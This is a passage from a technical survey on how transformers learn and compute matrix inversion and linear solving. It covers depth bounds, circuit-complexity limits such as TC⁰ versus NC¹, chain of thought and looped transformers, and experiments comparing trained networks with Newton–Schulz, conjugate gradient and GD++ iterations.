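The matrix W is symmetric and differs from prompt to prompt, and its eigenvalues lie between two fixed numbers, both strictly between 0 and 1. After T steps, the network must predict Wx_T, the expected next vector. The error is the expected squared distance between the prediction and Wx_T, for the worst W in the class.

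Cole and colleagues construct a linear transformer with order log T layers whose error is of order (log T)/T, which matches the 1/T error of least squares up to a logarithmic factor. Most of the layers run Richardson iteration, a form of gradient descent for solving a system of linear equations, on the covariance of the observed vectors. A final layer turns the solution into a prediction.

The number of layers grows only logarithmically with the number of observations because each layer reduces the iteration's error by a constant factor, and there is little benefit in reducing it far below the statistical error, which limits any method. Going from 1,000 to a million observations doubles the number of layers, while the error bound falls about 500-fold. The eigenvalues of W are bounded away from 1, which keeps convergence from becoming too slow. If none exceeds 0.9, for example, the true covariance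 has a condition number below 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3.

A single linear-attention layer is much less accurate. For a one-dimensional system with a number w in place of W, Cole and colleagues prove that its error stays above a positive constant however long the sequence becomes. If the noise variance is 1, the variance of x_t approaches 1/(1 − w²), and the average product of neighbouring values approaches w/(1 − w²). One gradient step estimates w by multiplying this average product by a fixed step size. The right step size is therefore 1 − w², which depends on the unknown w. A step size of 0.75 is correct for w = 0.5 but gives an estimate of 1.67 for w = 0.8.

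The layer in the theorem has one more free parameter, so its estimate has the form (aw + b)/(1 − w²). This equals w only where the line aw + b meets the curve w − w³. They meet at no more than two values of w between 0 and 1, so the estimate is wrong at all the others.

In ordinary regression with independent inputs, the input distribution doesn't depend on the hidden vector, so the weights can store a suitable step size. Here W generates each x_t, so the covariance changes with the task. Dependence between tokens causes trouble for a single layer because the covariance changes. The averages still converge over a long sequence, and independent inputs whose covariance varied between prompts would cause the same problem.

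The theorem covers only the one-dimensional case, for a transformer with no feed-forward step and some attention weights fixed at zero. Cole and colleagues expect it to extend further, but they leave open whether a constant number of layers greater than one is enough. For linear attention, the degree argument suggests it isn't, because a fixed number of layers can form only polynomials of limited degree in the two averages above, and no polynomial in them equals w throughout an interval. Fewer than log T layers may be enough, since Newton–Schulz iteration would need only about log log T steps, but its usual construction lets every token use the whole sequence, which this model doesn't allow.

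### Near singular matrices

Every bound so far grows with κ. Ji, Wu and Xi (2025), in *Rethinking Neural-based Matrix Inversion*, prove that when κ has no limit, no network from a very broad class can approximate the inverse. The class consists of networks for which a polynomial in the size of the inputs limits how fast the output can change, a weaker condition than a fixed limit on the slope. They show that fully connected layers, common activation functions and softmax attention belong to this class, as do networks composed of them.

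As an invertible matrix A approaches a singular matrix A₀ of rank n − 1, the norm of A⁻¹ grows without limit, because it exceeds a constant divided by the distance from A to A₀. A continuous network's output stays bounded near A₀, so its error also grows without limit, whatever its depth or width. For example, in one dimension, a network whose output never exceeds 1,000 near zero is off by at least 999,000 at 10⁻⁶, whose inverse is 1,000,000.

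Ji and colleagues also prove that, for n-by-n matrices drawn from a region that includes singular ones, the average of the network's error to the power k is infinite when k exceeds n². This result is weaker than it could be, because the proof uses only the distance to a single singular matrix, whereas singular matrices form a surface. The probability that a matrix falls within a small distance r of this surface is proportional to r, and the error there is about 1/r, so even the average error itself is infinite.

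This is consistent with the constructions, which assume eigenvalues between α and β with α above zero. Ji and colleagues similarly recommend excluding from the training data all matrices within some distance of a singular one. A matrix's distance to the nearest singular matrix equals its smallest singular value, so keeping that distance above α and the largest singular value below β keeps κ below β/α, as the constructions require.

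As the permitted distance shrinks, the number of layers grows, but only slowly if the network can square matrices. *Complexity bounds on neural networks for the solution of structured linear systems* (2026) gives a bound for networks that invert n-by-n matrices with a margin δ from singularity. The number of layers is at most a constant times

log₂ m · (log₂(1/ε) + log₂ m + log₂ n)

where m is about ln(2/(εδ))/δ for small δ. For 16-by-16 matrices and an error of 0.01, reducing the margin from 0.1 to 0.001 raises this bound about threefold. It tends to infinity as δ goes to zero, as the theorem of Ji and colleagues says it must.

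## What a constant number of layers cannot do as inputs grow

The bounds above concern approximate answers, with errors that shrink as layers are added. Other problems have only right or wrong answers, such as whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. For these, we can ask whether some fixed number of layers gives the right answer on inputs of every length. Researchers usually approach this by translating transformers into Boolean circuits, which complexity theorists have studied for decades.

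### Circuits of constant depth

A Boolean circuit passes n input bits through a network of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so solving a problem requires a family of circuits, one for each n. In the three classes below, the number of gates grows at most polynomially in n.

| Class | Gates | Depth | A problem in the class |
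|---|---|---|---|
| AC�0 | NOT, and AND and OR with any number of inputs | constant | Adding two n-bit numbers |
| TC�0 | The same, plus threshold gates | constant | Parity of n bits |
| NC¹ | NOT, and AND and OR with two inputs | order log n | Multiplying n permutations of five items |

Each class contains the ones above it. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a given number of its inputs are 1, so it can count in a single step. To compute the parity of n bits, n threshold gates in parallel test whether the input has at least one 1, at least two, and so on. Adding their outputs with alternating signs gives the parity. For example, three 1s give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and four give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. Several researchers proved in the early 1980s that no constant depth is enough for parity without threshold gates.

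### Why precision decides the class

A transformer layer adds, multiplies, exponentiates and divides, and constant-depth threshold circuits can do all of this. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) summarizes Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem that one pass through a fixed-depth transformer lies in TC⁰ if its numbers have on the order of log n bits.

A transformer needs about log₂ n bits of precision to count the ones among n input bits. Attention can average the input bits, but to distinguish 512 ones from 513 among 1,024 bits, it must distinguish 0.5 from 0.50098, which takes ten binary digits after the point. If the number of digits stays fixed while n grows, the network can't count, and it can compute only functions in AC⁰. Parity is not in AC⁰, so no fixed number of layers can compute it at every input length with this precision. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

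Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that transformers reach these upper limits when filler tokens are appended to the input. An ordinary transformer computes about n² attention scores per layer, while a circuit in TC⁰ may have n³ gates or more. The filler tokens carry no information, but they provide a place to compute the value of each gate. The position vectors encode which gates feed into each token's gate. With polynomially many filler tokens and a constant number of layers, such transformers compute exactly AC⁰ at constant precision and exactly TC⁰ at logarithmic precision.

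The result requires width times precision to be at least of order log n, since numbering n positions takes that many bits. Beyond this, increasing the width or raising the precision from logarithmic to polynomial adds no computational power. The results hold for both softmax attention and attention that splits its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. Without filler tokens, only the upper limits are certain, and Svete and colleagues conjecture that ordinary transformers can't compute everything in these classes.

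The weights may change with the input length n, but a program with little memory must be able to compute them. Otherwise the weights for length n could store the answer to an unsolvable problem, such as whether the n-th computer program ever halts.

Rounding limits what floating-point transformers can compute on long inputs, because repeatedly adding the same number can stop changing the sum. In 16-bit arithmetic, adding ones one at a time gets stuck at 2,048, because 2,049 rounds back down. A softmax denominator computed this way is the same for 3,000 equal scores as for 5,000. In *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, Park, Park and Hwang (2026) use this effect in their analysis of functions for which reordering the tokens only reorders the outputs. They prove that floating-point transformers can compute all such functions on short sequences, but not all of them on long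 ones. Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of its terms, so an attention layer can detect the order of most tokens without position vectors.

### Multiplying permutations

A 5×5 permutation matrix reorders five items. It has a single 1 in each row and column and 0s elsewhere. There are 120 such matrices, and multiplying any two gives another of the 120. Suppose a prompt contains n of them, one per token, and the network must output their product. The entries of the product are always 0 or 1 and there are only 120 possible answers, so the difficulty comes entirely from the length of the sequence.

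David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is complete for NC¹, which means that a constant-depth method for it would give one for every problem in NC¹. The proof builds an AND gate from four permutations. Let a send item 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1, and let b send 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. For two bits x and y, apply these in order:

- a if x is 1
- b if y is 1
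- the inverse of a if x is 1
- the inverse of b if y is 1

If either bit is 0, the remaining permutations cancel and every item returns to its place. If both are 1, the product sends 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1. This is again a cycle through all five items, so after relabelling it can serve as an input to the next gate. A circuit of depth D becomes a product of at most 4ᴰ permutations. When D is c log₂ n, this bound equals n²ᶜ, which is polynomial in n. The construction fails with only four items, because nesting such combinations eventually leaves every item in place. Products of permutations of four items can be computed in TC⁰.

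If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, then no transformer with a constant number of layers, logarithmic precision and polynomial width can multiply n permutations of five items for every n.

A number of layers that grows with log n is enough, because the network can multiply the permutations in pairs, just as it can combine bits in pairs to compute parity. This takes log₂ n rounds, which is 10 for n = 1,024 and 20 for about a million permutations. Each round fits in one layer. Attention copies a partner's 25 entries, and the feed-forward step multiplies the two matrices. Softmax and ReLU layers can only approximate products of arbitrary numbers, but here every entry is 0 or 1, and for such numbers

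ab = ReLU(a + b − 1)

holds exactly. One matrix product takes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 such units. A few more can round entries back to 0 or 1, so small errors from the softmax don't accumulate.

A network can multiply 1,024 permutations in seven layers instead of ten if each feed-forward step multiplies three at a time, using one unit for each possible triple of permutations (120³, or about 1.7 million units). If the width can grow polynomially with n, the number of layers falls to order log n / log log n, which still grows without limit. The theorem shows that every fixed number of layers fails eventually, but it doesn't give the length at which a 12-layer network fails, because for any single n even a very shallow network can store all the answers if it is wide enough.

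### Whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ

Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but nobody seems to have published a proof by late November 2026, even though AI systems have recently settled several old problems in the field. One of these results is Anthropic's proof that two classes of polynomials differ. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow writes that this proof provides no technique for separating traditional classes, which include TC⁰ and NC¹. Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) reviews that month's new proofs, and none of them separates TC⁰ from NC¹. No such separation appears among the titles of reports 280 to 327 in the 2026 listing of ECCC (2026), an online archive for complexity theory. Aaronson now expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long, but that wouldn't by itself separate TC⁰ from NC¹.

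Known lower bounds are surprisingly close to what is needed to prove that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. For certain NC¹-complete problems, a threshold circuit of depth d must have at least about n^(1 + 1/cᵈ) connections, where c is about 2.41. Chen and Tell proved in 2019 that the same bound with a constant c close enough to 1 would suffice.

*Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) points out that transformers also obey a stricter limit than TC⁰, because they lie in the part of it whose circuits a program with logarithmic memory can write down. A computer with logarithmic memory can simulate these circuits, so they can't solve every problem solvable with polynomial memory. This proves, without relying on any conjecture, that no transformer of this kind can decide whether a logical formula with alternating "for all" and "there exists"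 is true. But that problem is far harder than multiplying permutations.

### Linear equations modulo a prime

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the circuit argument to systems of linear equations in which all arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime p. Modulo 7, for example, the solution of 3x = 5 is x = 4, since 12 and 5 differ by 7. The answer 3 is not nearly right in any useful sense, even though it is next to 4, so methods that gradually reduce an error don't apply.

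They prove that, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed depth is enough for a transformer with logarithmic precision to output the solution directly for every number of unknowns, even if its width grows polynomially. The permutation problem shows why. Let P₁, …, P_n be the permutation matrices and e the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and take the equations

v₁ = P₁e, and v_t = P_t v_{t−1} for t = 2, …, n

This linear system has 5n unknowns and coefficients of 0, 1 and −1, so it makes sense modulo any prime. Its last vector, v_n, gives the position where the combined permutation puts the first item, and finding that position is already NC¹-complete. A constant-depth solver for linear equations would therefore put all of NC¹ in TC⁰.

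The limit disappears if the transformer can write out intermediate steps. Feng and colleagues construct a transformer of constant depth and width that solves the system by Gaussian elimination, rewriting the whole system each time it eliminates an unknown. To write each new coefficient, it looks up only a few earlier ones and does a little arithmetic modulo p. With m unknowns there are m rounds of about m² coefficients each, so the text grows like m³, which is on the order of a thousand tokens for 10 unknowns and a million for 100.

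Writing intermediate steps helps because each written token adds another pass through the network, so with L layers and T tokens, up to LT layers run in sequence instead of L. To multiply the permutations, the model can write the running product after each factor, which takes 1,024 tokens for n = 1,024, whereas multiplying in pairs takes ten layers. Filler tokens don't have this effect because the network processes them all at once, so a constant-depth transformer with polynomially many of them stays within TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that transformers with polynomially many written steps can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

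### Letting depth grow with log n

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that looped transformers can recognize every regular language by repeating a block of layers on the order of log n times. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize in one pass, and the permutation problem is an example with 120 states. Each symbol defines a map from old states to new ones, and the network can combine these maps in pairs, just as it combines permutations. Under the same conjecture about TC⁰, a fixed-depth network could recognize every regular language only if its width grew faster than any polynomial in n.

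The looped transformers also solve graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path connects two nodes. Each round can double the length of the paths found so far. Ten rounds are enough for a graph with 1,000 nodes, because a path that doesn't repeat a node has at most 999 edges, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Svete and colleagues show that order log n loops are enough for connectivity even at constant precision, if the width grows like log n and the input has filler tokens.

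More generally, they prove that transformers that repeat a block on the order of (log n)ᵈ times, for d of at least 1, can solve exactly the problems that circuits of that depth can solve. The equivalent circuits have threshold gates if the transformer's precision grows with n, but not if its precision is constant. Threshold circuits with depth on the order of log n are known to solve linear systems modulo a fixed prime, so a looped transformer with enough filler tokens can solve them by looping on the order of log n times instead of writing out Gaussian elimination. The filler tokens let it do a large amount of work in parallel rather than in sequence.

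Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, reach a similar conclusion from a different model. They compare layers with rounds of communication among many machines, each with limited memory. In their main example, the task is to start from the last token, find its most recent earlier occurrence, move to the token that followed it, and repeat this k times. A transformer can do all k steps in about log₂ k + 2 layers, or about 12 layers for k = 1,024, because each layer can double the number of steps covered. If each position stores the location reached after two steps, the next layer can look up what is stored at that location and get the location reached after four.

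Their lower bound, also of order log k, rests on a different conjecture, that such machines need order log n rounds to distinguish one long cycle from two cycles of half the length. This bound shows how fast the number of layers must grow, whereas TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ only rules out a constant number. However, it covers only networks whose width grows more slowly than the input, while the circuit bounds allow any polynomial width.

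### Why a few layers can still invert a matrix

Newton–Schulz iteration inverts a well-conditioned matrix of any size to high accuracy in seven steps. This is compatible with the claim that constant depth can't solve linear equations, and running the iteration on the permutation system shows why.

The matrix of that system is I − N, where N contains the permutation matrices in blocks just below the diagonal. If the iteration starts from the identity, the residual is N at first and N^(2ᵏ) after k steps. The blocks of N^(2ᵏ) are products of 2ᵏ consecutive permutations. For n = 1,024, the residual becomes exactly zero after ten steps. The iteration thus doubles the number of permutations in each product at every step, and it needs as many rounds as multiplying the permutations in pairs.

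The condition number κ also grows with n. It is close to 4n/π for any choice of permutations, which is about 1,304 for n = 1,024. The lower bound for linear attention is of order log κ, so it grows like log n on these matrices. A theorem that assumes κ ≤ 100 covers these systems only up to 78 permutations, so its result for a fixed number of layers does not apply to longer products.

In a chain like this, a bound on κ makes distant tokens matter less. Suppose each step also halves the vector, so that v_t = ½P_t v_{t−1}. Then κ is at most 3 for every n, but anything ten positions back has an effect of less than 0.001. A network allowed an error of that size can ignore most of the sequence. To recover the full product, it needs an error below about 2⁻ⁿ. The number of steps then grows like log n again, because the step count includes the term log₂ ln(1/ε), which is about 9.5 for n = 1,024.

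Allowing errors doesn't make inversion easier without the bound on κ. In the original system, every entry of the inverse is 0 or 1, so rounding an approximation with errors below one half gives the exact answer. Inverting to that accuracy is therefore as hard as multiplying the permutations. Modulo a prime, small errors and κ have no meaning, so the iteration can't rely on either. It still works for special matrices such as I − N, whose residual reaches exactly zero.

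Both kinds of theorem let width grow, so width doesn't explain the difference between them. The inversion constructions need width that grows with the matrix because they have to store it, and for 1,024 permutations the matrix has 5,120 rows and columns. The circuit bounds allow polynomial width.

The circuit bounds still hold under exact real arithmetic if the weights have limited precision. If the inputs have b binary digits after the point, a linear-attention layer at most triples that number, not counting the digits in its weights, so L layers produce up to about 3ᴸb digits. For fixed L this is a constant multiple of b, and constant-depth threshold circuits can do the arithmetic. In these constructions, exact arithmetic mainly removes rounding errors, which can ruin an ill-conditioned inversion. With no limit on precision, these bounds no longer apply, because a single weight can store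 a whole table of answers.

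## Evidence that training finds iterative procedures

Researchers have compared trained networks with numerical methods to test whether training finds weights like those in the constructions. Some compare the predictions after each layer with the successive estimates of a known method. Others use the trained weights to work out what each layer computes.

### Reading a prediction from every layer

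Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer, GPT-2-style network with softmax attention on the regression task of Garg and colleagues, using 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples. The network makes a prediction only after its last layer, so to get one from each earlier layer, they froze the trained weights and fitted a new linear readout to that layer's output.

They measured the similarity of two predictors in two ways. For the first, they collected each predictor's errors on all the examples in a prompt into a vector, took the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and averaged it over many prompts. For the second, they kept the prompt fixed, fitted a vector w to each predictor's predictions on many queries, and compared the directions of the two fitted vectors. For each layer, they then looked for the number of steps at which a numerical method was most similar to the network.

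The table gives the best matches by the first measure. Conjugate gradient is a classical method that uses its earlier steps to choose each new one, and the number of steps it needs grows like √κ.

| Layer | Newton–Schulz steps | Similarity | Conjugate gradient steps | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 | 0.937 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.923 | 2 | 0.923 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.927 | 4 | 0.930 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.954 | 7 | 0.957 |
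| 7 | 14 | 0.980 | about 15 | 0.982 |
| 8 | about 17 | 0.988 | about 29 | 0.990 |
| 9 | 20 | 0.993 | about 40 | 0.994 |

Each of these layers advances by about three Newton–Schulz steps. After layer 9, the predictions have nearly reached the least-squares solution. The number of gradient-descent steps needed to match each layer rises much faster, from about 50 at layer 6 to 200 at layer 7 and at least 900 at layer 9. Fu and colleagues conclude that the network converges at the rate of a second-order method, which corrects for differences in curvature between directions, rather than at the rate of gradient descent.

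The network can't be running the paper's own construction, which would need 28 layers for 20 steps. Linear attention couldn't perform three steps per layer, because three steps raise the degree of the polynomial eightfold and a linear attention layer can at most triple it. Softmax and feed-forward operations aren't subject to that limit. In a separate test with one head per layer, a width of 32 was enough to imitate least squares, although the construction stores at least 40 numbers per token.

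### Why matching predictions is weak evidence

Conjugate gradient matches every layer in the table at least as closely as Newton–Schulz iteration does. The case for a second-order method therefore depends on how the number of steps grows with each layer. It rises by a constant amount for Newton–Schulz and roughly doubles for conjugate gradient. Even this difference is not entirely reliable, because the changes that Fu and colleagues record beyond 20 steps of conjugate gradient presumably come from rounding. In exact arithmetic, conjugate gradient solves a 20-dimensional problem in at most 20 steps.

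BFGS, which builds an estimate of the inverse from successive gradients, also advances by a constant number of steps per layer from layer 6 to layer 11. Fu and colleagues therefore do not claim that the network runs Newton–Schulz iteration in particular.

Error similarity can also be high when two predictors have little in common. After the first layer, the network has an error similarity of 0.954 with a single step of gradient descent, but the fitted vectors have a similarity of only 0.07. The network's predictions are still near zero at that point, so its errors are roughly the labels with their signs reversed, and one small gradient step leaves almost the same errors.

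The methods are easier to tell apart on badly conditioned data. Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with inputs whose covariance matrix had ten eigenvalues of 100 and ten of 1. They drew new random eigenvectors for every prompt so that the weights couldn't store a suitable preconditioner. Gradient descent now needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the 12-layer network still performed like 21 steps of Newton–Schulz iteration. This is strong evidence that the network doesn't run plain gradient descent.

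The unchanged count of 21 is less informative. From the paper's starting point, Newton–Schulz should need about 13 more steps when κ increases a hundredfold. The match may stop at 21 because of rounding in the Newton–Schulz calculation. When a prompt has fewer than 20 examples, rounding errors in the directions with eigenvalue zero double at each step, and in 32-bit arithmetic they reach the size of the answer after about 23 doublings. In the well-conditioned test, the similarity does begin to fall after 21 steps.

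Fu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a memory of fixed size. It had ten layers and 5.3 million parameters, compared with 9.5 million for the transformer. A readout from its first layer predicted as well as one from its tenth, so stacking layers does not always produce gradual improvement. The LSTM's error was about the same as that of Newton–Schulz iteration after five steps, but unlike Newton–Schulz, it made larger errors on older examples than on recent ones. Its errors were most similar to those of online gradient descent, which uses each example once, as it arrives, with a similarity of 0.954, compared with 0.806 for the transformer.

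### Error against depth on small graphs

Cheng and colleagues trained linear transformers of different depths on random graphs with 10 nodes and either 20 or 45 edges to compute the pseudoinverse of the Laplacian, its square root and the heat kernel. In every case the loss fell roughly exponentially as they added layers.

Training became very difficult beyond five layers without rescaling every layer's output to a fixed size. This rescaling removes information about the size of the answer, so the networks learned the correct outputs only up to a constant factor. The loss therefore compares the output and the target after scaling both to length 1.

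Gradient descent and the power series would both produce an exponential decline. The faster construction for the pseudoinverse squares its error at each layer, so its curve would bend downward on a logarithmic plot. But many other methods also converge exponentially, and Cheng and colleagues did not compare the trained weights with the constructed ones.

Cheng and colleagues' eigenvector experiment gives a more specific clue to the procedure the networks learned. When trained to find all ten eigenvectors, the networks were generally more accurate on those with large eigenvalues. When trained only on the five with the smallest eigenvalues, they showed the reverse order. Subspace iteration would produce both orderings if it multiplied by the Laplacian A in the first case and by μI − A in the second. Cheng and colleagues point out that a network that first computed the pseudoinverse would also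 produce the second ordering.

### A rule recovered from the weights

Identifying the procedure from the weights is more convincing because it doesn't require a list of candidate methods in advance. *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* takes this approach with linear attention. The researchers trained networks to fill in a missing 2-by-2 corner of a rank-10, 20-by-20 matrix with a condition number of around 1,000. When only one number is missing, the task is linear regression, where each complete row is an example with its last entry as the label, and the incomplete row is the query.

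Removing all but one of the eight heads in each layer had little effect on the error. The products of the weight matrices were nearly diagonal, with only three distinct numbers per layer. In the notation of the gradient-descent construction, where token j holds an input x_j and a residual r_j, each layer performs two updates:

x_j ← x_j − ηρ Σ (x_iᵀx_j) x_i

r_j ← r_j − γρ Σ (x_iᵀx_j) r_i

The sums run over the examples, and the query's token follows the same rule. The second line is the gradient step from the construction of von Oswald and colleagues. The first line extends that construction by having the layer change the inputs as well.

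The constants are η ≈ 1 and γ ≈ 1.9 in every layer. The factor ρ is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of S, the sum of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ. Since the weights can't adapt to each prompt, ρ uses the largest eigenvalue that typically occurs in a training batch. It differs between layers because the inputs, and therefore S, do too.

The researchers then compared the extracted rule with the trained networks. Over ten training runs, the mean squared difference between the token contents of the two was at most 0.00053 per entry in any layer. The entries of the input matrix have a mean square of roughly 0.1, so the typical difference is several percent of a typical entry. The researchers found the same rule when each attention head could see only part of the data. When they limited the queries and keys to five dimensions, the networks applied the rule to what looked like random projections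 of the inputs.

### How the rule improves the conditioning

The first update multiplies every input, including the query's, by the matrix I − ηρS. Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, this shrinks the inputs by the factor 1 − ηρλ, so the eigenvalue becomes

λ(1 − ηρλ)²

The largest eigenvalues shrink most, which brings them closer to the small ones. The gradient step multiplies the error along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − γρλ. The residuals remain an exact linear function of the new inputs, so the next layer's regression problem is equivalent but has a smaller condition number.

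Suppose S has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, η = 1/3 and γ = 1 (the constants in the paper's convergence theorem), and ρ is computed exactly for each layer. The first layer completely removes the error at the larger eigenvalue. The table tracks the error at the smaller eigenvalue.

| Layers | Condition number of S | Error left at the smaller eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 20.2 | 0.968 |
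| 4 | 4.4 | 0.821 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.360 |
| 8 | 1.003 | 0.0069 |
| 9 | 1.00001 | 0.000024 |

A tenth layer would reduce the error to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Gradient descent with unchanged inputs and a step size of 1 needs 1,060 layers to reach the accuracy that this rule reaches in nine. Newton–Schulz iteration needs 11 steps if it starts from the identity.

The speed is similar because, if we rescale the matrix of inputs X after each layer so that its largest singular value is 1, the first update becomes (3X − XXᵀX)/2, the classical rule for setting all singular values to 1. The paper describes it as the iteration for inverting a matrix. That rule is slightly different, but both square the error once it is small.

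The convergence theorem does not cover the constants the networks learned. With η = 1, a direction in which ρλ is exactly 1 disappears from the inputs after one layer, while the gradient step multiplies the error there by −0.9. Later layers can't remove that error, because the inputs no longer vary in that direction. Most prompts probably avoid this because ρ is set for the largest of the 1,024 matrices in a batch, so ρλ is well below 1 for the others. If a matrix is slightly larger than the one used to set ρ, 1 − 1.9ρλ drops below −1 and the error grows. The training loss occasionally spiked, which the researchers attribute to unusually large matrices.

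### GD++ and the choice of name

Von Oswald and colleagues had already found the same rule, which they called GD++, for ordinary regression, where a single number is missing. Their trained multi-layer networks did better than plain gradient descent, and they attributed the improvement to the change to the inputs. They interpreted the rule as gradient descent with preconditioning.

Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) later showed that, with suitable constants, this preconditioning reduces the dependence on the condition number κ to log κ. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this as a variant of gradient descent that can imitate Newton–Schulz iteration. *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* reports that training finds such constants on its own.

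Whether trained transformers use gradient descent or a second-order method therefore depends partly on how the terms are defined. Each layer takes a gradient step but also transforms the data, so the √κ lower bound doesn't apply and the sequence of layers converges like a second-order method.

*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) gives a construction for a simple regression task and finds that a linear-attention network, trained with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, mainly uses that construction. The weights don't fully explain what the trained network does.

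### Softmax attention with random rotations

In *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) recovered a rule from softmax attention. They trained attention-only networks on random systems of 15 linear equations in 15 unknowns. To make the weights easier to interpret, they randomly rotated the data before each layer and rotated the result back afterward. The rotations don't change the answer, but they stop the network from relying on particular coordinates.

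Two numbers then described most of what a layer does, one scaling the attention scores and the other scaling the values. When the researchers replaced the trained weights in all layers with these numbers, the new predictions explained more than 98 percent of the variance of the original ones. Each layer changes every equation by adding a multiple of a weighted average of the equations to it, on both sides, so the true solution still satisfies the new equations.

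These additions again improved the conditioning. The median condition number of the matrix of dot products between equations fell from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer. The error did not fall with depth as it does in gradient descent or conjugate gradient, so comparing predictions with those of known methods would have missed this procedure.

Lutz and colleagues turned the procedure their network learned into a stand-alone preconditioning method with no trained parts. It improved the conditioning of all 31 matrices they took from a public collection. However, their network includes random rotations that continually mix the equations, which accounts for part of the result. Ordinary softmax transformers have no such rotations and may learn a different procedure.

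### A proof that training converges

Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* that training leads looped linear attention to implement gradient descent. Their model applies one layer L times to a noiseless regression prompt whose inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ. With the weights that minimize the average squared error, it performs L steps of preconditioned gradient descent, using a preconditioner close to Σ⁻¹.

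The second part of the proof concerns how training gets there. The loss is not a convex function of the preconditioner, so training could in principle stop at a poor solution. When Σ is the identity, Gatmiry and colleagues rule this out by showing that the squared length of the gradient is at least

(loss)^(2 − 1/L) / 16

as long as the loss is above a small threshold. The gradient therefore can't vanish while the loss is still large, and gradient flow (training with infinitely small steps) keeps reducing the loss until it reaches the threshold.

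A simple case shows why training can reach only one solution. With unlimited examples and a preconditioner equal to a times the identity, the loss is m(1 − a)^(2L), where m is the number of input coordinates. Its only minimum is at a = 1. Most of the proof deals with how prompts vary randomly when each has finitely many examples.

The theorem's condition for locating the minimum requires about 1.7 × 10¹³ examples per prompt for 10-dimensional inputs and five loops. The experiments suggest that far fewer are enough, because the trained preconditioner came close to the identity even with fewer examples than input coordinates.

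The restrictions on the weights matter more, because they leave the network unable to do anything other than preconditioned gradient descent. The layer may not change the inputs, which excludes GD++, and the convergence proof fixes everything except the preconditioner. The proof therefore shows that training finds the right preconditioner, but not that training would arrive at gradient descent if other methods were possible. Σ is also the same for every prompt, and with so many examples a single gradient step would already be nearly exact. Whether training converges when each layer has different weights remains an open problem.

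In one experiment, Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks with only two or five loops, then ran them for more loops. The networks kept improving, including on inputs with a different covariance matrix. A network that had merely learned to give good predictions after five loops would not be expected to improve at the sixth, so this experiment tests for an iterative procedure in a way that the comparisons by layer do not.

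A model can also learn a different method from the one it is trained to imitate. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* analyzes a single softmax layer trained on targets from an ordinary gradient step. The layer can't match these targets exactly. The paper proves that it instead converges to a step of normalized gradient descent, on slightly rescaled data and with a different step size.

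## Where trained transformers depart from the constructions

If each layer of a network runs one or more steps of an iterative method, adding layers should keep lowering the error until rounding stops it. Comparing a network's predictions with those of known methods hardly tests this, because two predictors can look alike even when neither is accurate to many digits. Liu and colleagues, who proved that a softmax head can't square numbers exactly, tested it directly and found that their trained transformers stopped improving while the error was still much too large for rounding to explain.

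### The precision plateau

Liu and colleagues distinguish two versions of least squares. In the statistical version, which most research on in-context learning studies, the examples are few or noisy, and a network does well if it comes close to the best possible estimator. In the numerical version, the goal is to solve a system to as many digits as the hardware can hold. In 32-bit arithmetic, that means an error of about 10⁻⁷, or a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹⁴.

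They trained softmax transformers with up to 64 layers to solve for 5 unknowns, given 20 equations without noise in the prompt. At first the transformers' error fell faster with depth than gradient descent's, which agrees with Fu and colleagues. The gains then shrank, and the networks with 32 and 64 layers hardly differed. The deepest ones reached a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁸, while gradient descent continued to machine precision, an error almost a million times lower.

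An error of 10⁻⁸ is small enough for most purposes, because a typical unknown is off by only about 0.0001. But any method that reduces its error by a constant factor per layer would improve more than this with 32 extra layers.

In a second test, Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on matrices with a largest singular value of 5 and a condition number of 5, then multiplied the regression targets by ten. Gradient descent that starts from zero is linear in the targets, so its squared error after any fixed number of steps would grow a hundredfold. The transformer's squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸. The lowest error that any of their transformers reached was 10⁻⁸, which such an increase would raise to 1.

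### Architecture or training

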